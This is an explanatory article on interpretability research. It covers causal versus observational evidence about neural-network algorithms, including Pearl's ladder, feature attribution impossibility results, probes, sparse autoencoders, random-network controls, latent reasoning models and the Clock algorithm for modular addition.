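# Black-box attribution and causal mechanisms in interpretability research

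## What does it mean to explain a model's behaviour causally?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the answer in a network's internal computations. The field exists because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Nobody wrote down how a trained language model adds two numbers or declines a dangerous request, so researchers have to infer it. Many published findings take the form "the model uses algorithm A", but researchers disagree about what kind of evidence can support such a claim. Critics hold that correct outputs and suggestive patterns in a network's activity are only correlational evidence until someone shows a causal link.

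### Inside a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps, arranged in layers. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Layer k computes aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), where a₀ is the input and the last layer's result is the output. The numbers aₖ, called activations, depend on the input, whereas the weights stay the same after training.

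Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and small networks called MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the token's vector. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head can bring information from "Eiffel" to the last word. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs both add their results to the token's vector, so later components work on the sum of what earlier ones contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's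 is about 2.7 times as likely.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an optimiser, usually a variant of stochastic gradient descent, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) puts the number of these adjustments in the trillions. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in seed can end with different weights. The procedure doesn't specify an algorithm for the model to use, so any internal arrangement that predicts well is acceptable.

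### Why outputs do not fix an algorithm

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One loops, starting a total at zero and adding 1, then 2, and so on up to n. For n = 4, the total runs through 1, 3, 6 and 10. The other uses the formula n(n+1)/2, and for n = 4 it computes 5, then 20, then 10. Both give the same answer for every positive n, so someone who sees only the inputs and answers could not tell which program was running, even after testing a million values.

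The loop and the formula do not agree on every input. *Sum of 1 to n* (Wermelinger, 2024) implements both in Python and shows that the bare formula goes wrong below −1. At n = −5 it returns 10, where the loop returns 0. Adding a condition that returns 0 whenever n is below 1 removes the difference. The programs also differ in speed: at n = 1024, the loop took about 23,000 nanoseconds and the formula about 100. An observer can therefore tell the programs apart by trying a wider range of inputs or by timing them. Timing is of little use with a standard transformer, because it runs through the same layers to produce a token whatever number is in the prompt. Unusual inputs help more, but only if the candidate algorithms give different outputs on some of them.

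Different algorithms can produce the same output for every input. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and add two, or add one and double the sum. Since 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equal for every x, testing inputs can't show which algorithm the network uses. On the usual view, it implements the first only if some internal part corresponds to 2x, and the second only if some internal part corresponds to x + 1.

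Morrison notes that researchers have rarely found such parts, and proposes using learning speed instead to define which algorithm a network implements. A network that implements 2x + 2 should need one adjustment to learn 4x + 2 but two to learn 4x + 4, and the reverse should hold for a network that implements 2(x + 1). To demonstrate this, Morrison trained two networks of the same shape on 2x + 2 from different starting weights, then retrained them on new mappings. One was faster at learning 4x + 4, the other at learning 4x + 2. The test is ingenious, but it doesn't rely on outputs alone, since the experimenter has to change the network's weights. By Morrison's own account, it also makes the algorithm depend on the learning rule and the training data.

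Behaviour is still useful evidence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that careful studies of edge cases and patterns of breakdown can reveal behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes inference from behaviour alone as difficult but not necessarily impossible, and adds that neural activity alone rarely suffices either. Behavioural evidence is better at ruling out algorithms than at identifying a single one. In the summing example, an answer of 0 at −5 rules out the bare formula but doesn't establish the loop, because the corrected formula also gives 0.

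### The critique and its two questions

"Black-box attribution" is a working label, not a standard technical term, for a claim about which algorithm a model uses, inferred from its inputs and outputs without tracing its internal steps. In the literature, "attribution" usually means scoring the parts of an input by their influence on an output, or tracing an output back to training examples. Barez and colleagues treat these two meanings separately in their survey.

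Suppose a model answers long additions correctly, except for occasional mistakes where a schoolchild would forget to carry a digit. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, recovers the carried digit from layer 10 with 99% accuracy. A researcher concludes that the model does schoolbook addition. Schoolbook addition would explain these observations, but so could a network that reached its answers some other way and produced the carried digit as a by-product that no later step used. More test problems and a more accurate probe would not help, because both accounts predict the same results. To establish more than that schoolbook addition fits the data so far, the researcher would need to show either that changing the supposed step changes the answer as the algorithm requires, or that some feature of training pushed the network towards this algorithm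 rather than another.

The example includes a probe because the critique also applies to methods that look inside the model. A probe reads activations, but the method is still observational because the researcher changes nothing. Some critics object even to papers that do intervene. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers report good scores on various checks as causal support without stating the assumptions under which those checks would single out one explanation. They write that "validation is not identification." None of the 10 papers they audited had a section setting out such assumptions, and a second audit of 30 papers by two human coders had similar results. Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers deliberately rather than at random, and a paper can state its assumptions without giving them a section, so the audits are better evidence about reporting habits than about how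 many findings are wrong.

The critique also conflates two questions. One concerns the internal causal pathway, which is the chain of computations in the trained network that leads from a particular input to a particular output. The other concerns the training cause, which is whatever in the data, architecture, optimiser or starting weights made the network learn one algorithm rather than another. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher who argues that the field neglects training history, described the difference to Quanta Magazine as how a model works versus why it works that way.

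To trace a pathway, a researcher changes an activation in a trained network and observes the output, whereas finding a training cause requires changing some condition of training, training again and seeing which algorithm results. Neither result can replace the other. Showing that a network computes x + 1 in its second layer and doubles the result afterwards doesn't establish whether another seed would have produced a network that doubles first. Conversely, Morrison's two networks shared an architecture and a training task, so the difference between them probably comes from their starting weights, but knowing this doesn't identify which neurons carry out the calculation. Similarly, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to settings and starting weights led networks trained on the same modular addition data to learn qualitatively different algorithms.

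### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The standard tool for sorting causal claims is a hierarchy due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often pictured as a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association, concerns which things occur together. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which sales records alone can establish. The middle rung, intervention, concerns the effects of an action, such as taking toothpaste off the shelves. Sales records don't settle what would happen then, because people who care about hygiene may simply buy both. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a customer who bought floss would still have bought it if the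 shop had been out of toothpaste. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the lower kinds, but the reverse does not hold. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) includes a proof that the formal language for each level can express strictly more than the languages below it.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to language models, with refusal as the running example. A chat model refuses some harmful requests and complies with others. Let x be the prompt, h the representation at a chosen layer (the activations or a re-expression of them), and y the model's response, coded 1 if it refuses and 0 if it complies.

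The associational question is whether

p(y | h) ≠ p(y),

that is, whether the probability of refusal given h differs from the probability of refusal overall. If a probe can predict refusals from h, it does. The researcher may then say that refusal is decodable from this layer. The result does not justify saying that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it. Earlier layers might detect something else, aggressive wording for example, that separately affects both h and the output. A hidden common cause of this sort is a confounder, and it can make h look important when changing h would do nothing. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, complain that existing causal methods for explaining black-box predictions assume there is no unmeasured confounding at all.

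For the interventional question, the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h′ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl's notation uses "do" to mark the difference between finding a value and setting it. The quantity of interest is

p(y | do(h := h′)),

which the researcher compares with the baseline p(y), or with the result of setting h to something else. Setting h by hand cuts it off from the earlier layers, so an upstream confounder can no longer create the link. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average, is an experiment of this kind, and so is activation patching, which copies in the activation from a different run. If the refusal rate moves, the researcher may say that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. Calling h *the* refusal mechanism would go too far, because other routes through the network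 may have the same effect. So would a prediction about new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

The counterfactual question concerns a single run. On some prompt x₀ a jailbreak succeeded: the model had representation h₀ and gave a harmful answer y₀. The researcher looks for a value h′ such that

y[h←h′](x₀) = refusal,

meaning that this very run would have ended in a refusal had h been h′. A success covers this one pass through the network. It carries over to other prompts only with the help of a structural model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes and on outside factors. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims in interpretability as interventional results in stronger wording, because a proper counterfactual takes three steps. The researcher has to infer the background factors behind the observed run, then change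 the variable, then recompute the outcome with those background factors held fixed. Standard activation patching supplies only the change.

That seems too strict for raw activations. Once the weights, the prompt and the seed for sampling tokens are fixed, no hidden background factors remain, and a researcher can rerun the network with one vector replaced to see what would have happened. The difficulty arises when the variable is a concept, such as whether the model has classed a request as harmful. The researcher then has to specify which activations make up the concept and what else should stay the same when it changes.

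Changing the prompt is also an intervention, written p(y | do(x = x′)), and anyone with a chat window can perform it. Nothing inside the model causes the prompt, so setting a prompt and observing one lead to the same distribution of outputs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) derives a strong version of this result: probabilities at all three levels of the causal ladder take the same form, though they differ in meaning, as long as one conditions only on the root variable, the one with no causes within the system. Black-box work can therefore yield causal knowledge, for instance that rephrasing a request as fiction makes refusal rarer, but it doesn't show how the input produces that effect on the output.

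In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of each claim with what its method could establish. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded for a higher rung than the method reached, typically a patching result that the paper reports as "the circuit" for a task. This figure is uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding, agreement among the seven models that repeated it was only moderate, and the share falls to 47% without the cases that depend on conventional phrases. The study also measures only wording, and a paper can overstate a finding and still be right about the network.

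### When the evidence fits several answers

Evidence from the right rung of the causal ladder can still fail to settle a question, so it helps to start with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer it. "What does this layer do?" is too vague to have an estimand. A researcher could instead ask how far the refusal rate on 500 specific prompts falls when they set the layer's output to its average. Questions about training can also have estimands, such as how much the share of runs that end in algorithm A changes when the training set doubles in size.

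An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that an observer cannot tell apart with the available ways of interacting with the system. For an observer who tests only positive numbers and has no clock, the loop and the formula belong to one class. Testing −5 distinguishes the uncorrected formula from the loop and the corrected formula, and a clock then distinguishes those two. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence and assumptions determine a single answer. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and different values for different classes. Measuring it therefore shows which class is right, but not which hypothesis within that class.

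Looking inside a network does not necessarily narrow the class to one member. In Morrison's pair of algorithms, a neuron whose activation tracks x + 1 also tracks 2x, because each number can be calculated from the other. A probe that finds one will therefore find the other. Interventions can't distinguish the two algorithms either if the researcher is free to relabel the neuron's values. The activation that stands for "x + 1 = 7" also stands for "2x = 12", and both algorithms predict an output of 14. To choose between them, the researcher has to add an assumption about what makes a part of the network correspond to a step in an algorithm.

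Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this sort of ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They divide an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both, each in several places. They counted an algorithm as implemented if interventions on it and on the network had the same effects. They also found many circuits, or subsets of the neurons and connections, that computed XOR without error on their own. The ambiguity may not be limited to networks this small, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure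 but work interchangeably in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### What full access to the weights provides

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) says that, in an obvious sense, people already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. Anyone with the weights can compute each activation from the ones before it, change any of them and see exactly what follows. Neuroscientists and economists have nothing comparable for the systems they study. But a reader can't tell from a list of several billion multiplications whether a model carries digits when it adds, or whether it will still add correctly when the numbers get longer.

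The explanation people want is at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the bare input-output function and the low-level detail. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) notes that one could argue the complete sequence of a network's weight matrices is already an algorithm, but holds that explanation requires a much more compact description of the same computation.

A shorter description can leave out so much that it no longer describes this network in particular. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Faithfulness doesn't require one privileged level of detail. Williams and colleagues, who take mechanistic explanation to mean showing how organised parts and their activities produce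 a phenomenon, point out that mechanisms nest. A neuron's firing is a simple step in one account and, in another, something to explain by the opening and closing of ion channels. Two researchers can therefore describe the same network by different algorithms without contradicting each other, provided they work at different levels. This doesn't reconcile the rival explanations of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues found conflicting answers even when they held the behaviour and the style of simplification fixed.

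A researcher with the model's weights can at least test the predictions of a compact algorithm. If a network sums the numbers from 1 to n by looping, then adding 2 to its running total partway through should raise the answer by 2, whatever n is. If it uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, adding 2 to the intermediate value n + 1 should raise the answer by n. Before running either experiment, the researcher has to propose which activations hold the running total or the value n + 1.

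## What can be learned by observation alone?

Researchers usually guess where a network stores a running total by observing it. They run the trained network on many inputs, record its outputs or activations, and look for a pattern that a particular algorithm would produce. The main tools are feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input; probes, which test activations for a property the researcher has in mind; and sparse autoencoders, which search activations for properties not specified in advance. All three have produced plausible results on networks with random weights, so it matters which claim each one supports.

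### Feature attribution

Feature attribution takes a model, one input and one output score, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. It returns a number for each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word or the applicant's income. For images, researchers usually draw the numbers as a heat map called a saliency map.

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output changes with feature j. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2), so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03.

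Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and are best known in machine learning through SHAP, divide up the output instead. They need a baseline, which is an input or a distribution of inputs that represents having no information. The method switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. With a baseline of (0, 0), the output of the product model goes from 0 to 6. Whichever feature switches last is credited with all 6, so each feature averages 3. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and also gives each feature 3.

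The scores (3, 2) and (3, 3) don't conflict, because they measure different things. A gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input, while Shapley values divide the output's difference from the baseline among the inputs, under one rule for sharing. Neither identifies the algorithm a network uses. One network could multiply x₁ by x₂ directly, and another could compute ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which always gives the same number. All three methods would give both networks identical scores.

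### The impossibility theorem

Many users want something more modest than an algorithm, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the chance of a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer even this. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores φⱼ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

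Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline.

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, but the plain gradient is not complete.

The theorem also has two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the small interval that the user is asking about. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that interval and are piecewise linear outside it, which neural networks of moderate size satisfy. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Call "rises" the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of accepting it when it is true, and sensitivity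 is the probability of rejecting it when the output in fact falls, both taken for the least favourable model. Any rule that relies on the attribution alone then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin toss already does that well.

A model with one feature is enough to see why. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(x) − E[f(X)], whatever the slope at x. If the baseline is the single value 0 and the input is 1, any model that outputs 0 at both points gets a score of 0. This includes a model that dips to −1 halfway and is rising at x = 1, as well as one that climbs to 1 halfway and is falling at x = 1. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, since we can choose models in which the other features have no effect.

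This is a worst-case result, and a network trained on real data may be far from the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of eight standard datasets, they trained ten networks with different seeds, sampled 20 test inputs, and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied a feature directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. They recommend a simple alternative, which is to change the feature, run the model again, and repeat.

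Correlated features also make it harder to rank features by importance. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, two equally accurate models can rely on different columns, and a faithful ranking must then differ between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once under such conditions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also shows that scoring features in groups can avoid the problem.

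### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Attributions describe what influences a model's prediction, but people often read them as showing what causes the outcome in the world. Suppose a model predicts disease from X-rays partly by using a watermark that one hospital prints on its images. A good attribution method should give the watermark a high score because it affects the prediction, even though it doesn't cause the disease. It is just as easy to wrongly dismiss a real risk factor, which can score zero because the model gets the same information from something correlated with it.

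*Explainable AI Is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) separates the predictive model from the causal model of the world. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while a question about feature weights is about the predictive model. An applicant who asks how to reverse a loan rejection needs both models, because taking a better-paid job may also change the applicant's address, debts and length of employment, which the predictive model then takes as inputs.

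Some questions that seem to be only about a model also depend on causes in the world. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, consider a model that rates the attractiveness of faces in photographs, and ask how it would have rated a person had they smiled. Smiling also changes the cheekbones, and a model that takes in raw pixels contains no information about how the photograph would have changed. Hwang and colleagues proved that such a model is never enough on its own to answer questions of this sort. A model that works from named features can be enough, provided it leaves out features that are effects of the one in question. For the question about smiling, it must not use cheekbones. Making a model suitable for more of these questions lowers its accuracy.

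### Probes

A researcher trains a probe to predict a label for each input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of one layer. High accuracy on new inputs shows only that the label can be decoded from that layer, but researchers usually want to conclude that the network itself computes parts of speech.

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the activations encode the property being tested. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and training the same probe to predict the tags. A probe can only succeed at this control task by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language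 model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence about what ELMo's activations encode. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

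Selectivity, which Barez and colleagues still present as the way to put probe accuracy in context, has a weakness. Control accuracy depends on the network as well as on the probe, because activations that preserve the identity of each word make the random tags easier to learn. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags. Its selectivity made it look like the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of extracting a property as well as the final accuracy.

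Better controls of this sort still do not show whether the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

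Most of that information seems to have come from word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words at the input, which Ravichander and colleagues had taken from an earlier model. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, starting training with random embeddings instead cut the tense probe's accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4% for the same type of network. These networks predate transformers, but current models have far more capacity to carry information their task doesn't require.

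To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, researchers can remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words. In their analyses, how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it harmed performance on the task.

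### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. Reading neurons one by one isn't a good substitute, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x, turns it into a much longer vector z whose entries are mostly zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

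z = f(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

In the standard design, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries in z. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, a typical autoencoder turns 2,304 numbers into 73,728. Researchers call each entry of z a latent and hope each corresponds to one concept.

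Tens of thousands of latents are too many to describe by hand, so a language model reads the passages on which each latent is most active and writes a label. In a common scoring method, a language model then sees the label alongside passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit it. A good score is evidence that the latent tends to be active on text matching the label. It does not establish that the network uses the latent, or even that the autoencoder has divided the activations correctly.

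In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the features that make up artificial data. They built 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three recovered just 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type found 3 of the 3,200. Sparse autoencoders can therefore recover the true features, but good reconstruction is not evidence that they have done so.

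They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near random values. These partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. The similar scores are less of a concern for one of the three frozen designs, which let each latent's direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction that has moved that far can have a component of 0.6 along a direction learned in training. Even so, if a metric barely separates the two kinds of autoencoder, a high score on it is weak evidence that either kind has found the network's own concepts.

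### Tests on randomised networks

If a method finds the same evidence in a network with random weights as in a trained one, that evidence can't show what training produced. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps throughout. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

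A method can fail the test without being faulty, because the result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this using images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both plain and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for networks with random weights.

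Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to labelled autoencoder latents. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label each one and score the labels. The control scored near chance, but the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones in many settings, particularly at the larger sizes.

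The reason appears to be that many latents respond to a single word. In an untrained network, one latent was active on "papers", and its label correctly identified that word. A random network can produce such latents because it still turns the same word into a similar vector each time. Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, but not in the randomised models. They therefore conclude only that a high average label score can't show whether autoencoders find anything real in trained models.

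*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a BERT model with entirely random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the word vectors in each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

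They propose a test that any interpretability method can use. The researcher picks a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network. The next step is to make B copies of the network with the same architecture and new random weights, apply the same method to each copy, including training a new probe, and compute T again. The p-value is

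p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well. Random guessing, the usual baseline, is much easier to beat because a random network passes on a good deal of information about its input words.

With 20 random copies and 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, tested on 500 sentences, only the middle layers still differed significantly from the random copies, and the effect sizes shrank substantially. The test is coarse because the smallest possible p-value with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048. A single random copy that matches the trained model is enough to push a result above the usual threshold of 0.05, and no result could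 survive a standard correction for testing all twelve of BERT's layers. The later layers showed a growing advantage on sentiment, which a test with more random copies might well have confirmed.

Passing the test shows that training strengthened a pattern, but not whether the network uses the pattern or which part of training strengthened it.

### A current case: latent reasoning

Language models often solve problems better if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Latent reasoning models instead feed an internal vector back in as the next input several times before answering. Researchers call these vectors latent thoughts and have searched them for signs of recognisable algorithms.

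Earlier work had reported two such signs. When a model called Coconut worked on problems about routes through a graph, its thoughts seemed to hold several candidate nodes at once and gradually narrow to the right one. This resembles breadth-first search, which checks every node one step away before moving on to those two steps away. When a model called CODI worked on arithmetic problems, researchers could decode intermediate results from its thoughts, as if from a scratchpad.

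Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, reproduced both patterns and then looked for them in models that lacked the supposed cause. They trained all the models from GPT-2 small. One control followed Coconut's curriculum, which in stages replaces written steps with thoughts, but used fixed learned tokens in place of the vectors fed back in. This control still showed the search pattern. Another control kept the feedback but disrupted the curriculum by mixing in other stages 30% of the time, and the pattern reversed. So the search pattern cannot be a signature of feedback, and it appears to depend heavily on the curriculum. The scratchpad pattern is not a signature of feedback either, because the control without feedback yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI did.

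Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Graph problems | Graph, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disrupted curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

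On graph problems, Coconut showed a textbook search pattern but performed just as well without it. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI clearly relied on their thoughts, while the model trained with the disrupted curriculum performed better without them. One could not have predicted these differences from how readable the thoughts were.

Thoughts that a model doesn't need can still influence its answers. When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive, Coconut's answers to graph problems changed far more often than when they amplified random directions. The model may have had another way to reach the answer, which it used when the thoughts were gone. These are small models with six thoughts each, trained separately for each task, so the results may not apply to larger systems. But the original claims were also about Coconut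 and CODI, and for these models the patterns don't support the mechanisms that researchers had inferred from them.

### What observation can establish

Patterns in activations can rule out an algorithm, as outputs can. For example, an ordered scratchpad should hold the first step of the calculation in the first thought, the second step in the second, and so on. Aswal and colleagues found that this alignment fell sharply with depth in every model they tested, which counts against an ordered scratchpad.

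A missing signature is stronger evidence if the method would have detected it had it been present. Aswal and colleagues decoded the thoughts by passing them through the part of the model that turns final vectors into words, so they would have missed an intermediate result in some other format. A failed linear probe has the same limitation, since the network may encode the property non-linearly. Outputs don't raise this problem, so a single answer was enough to rule out the bare formula in the summing example.

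Most causal experiments also start from observation. If a saliency map highlights a watermark, a researcher can cover the watermark and run the model again. Labelled latents help researchers narrow tens of thousands of candidates to a few worth ablating, and a probe that beats its random counterparts only in the middle layers suggests where to intervene. These methods take little enough compute to run across a whole model, and a false lead does little harm if someone follows it up. They are most informative when rival algorithms would produce different patterns, as they do for modular addition.

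## Which algorithm do networks use for modular addition?

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock face. Modulo 12, 8 + 6 = 2, because six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. The task suits interpretability research because small networks can learn it perfectly and researchers can test every input. Modulo 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers. In 2023, two groups reported that networks solve it with different algorithms, now called the Clock and the Pizza. Later papers have questioned whether the two are really different. The dispute is hard to settle with black-box attribution because both algorithms give the same answers and differ mainly in how confident the network should be.

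### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out an algorithm, which they named Fourier multiplication and Zhong and colleagues later renamed the Clock.

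Let p be the modulus, k a whole number called the frequency, and w = 2πk/p. The network represents each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. With k = 1, the numbers sit in order like the hours on a clock. The network then adds the two angles by means of the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Each term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, so the network needs a way to multiply. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the logit

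cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. With p = 113 and k = 1, the values of c on either side still get 0.998, which leaves little margin for error. The network therefore adds the logits from several frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. The main network in the study used five frequencies.

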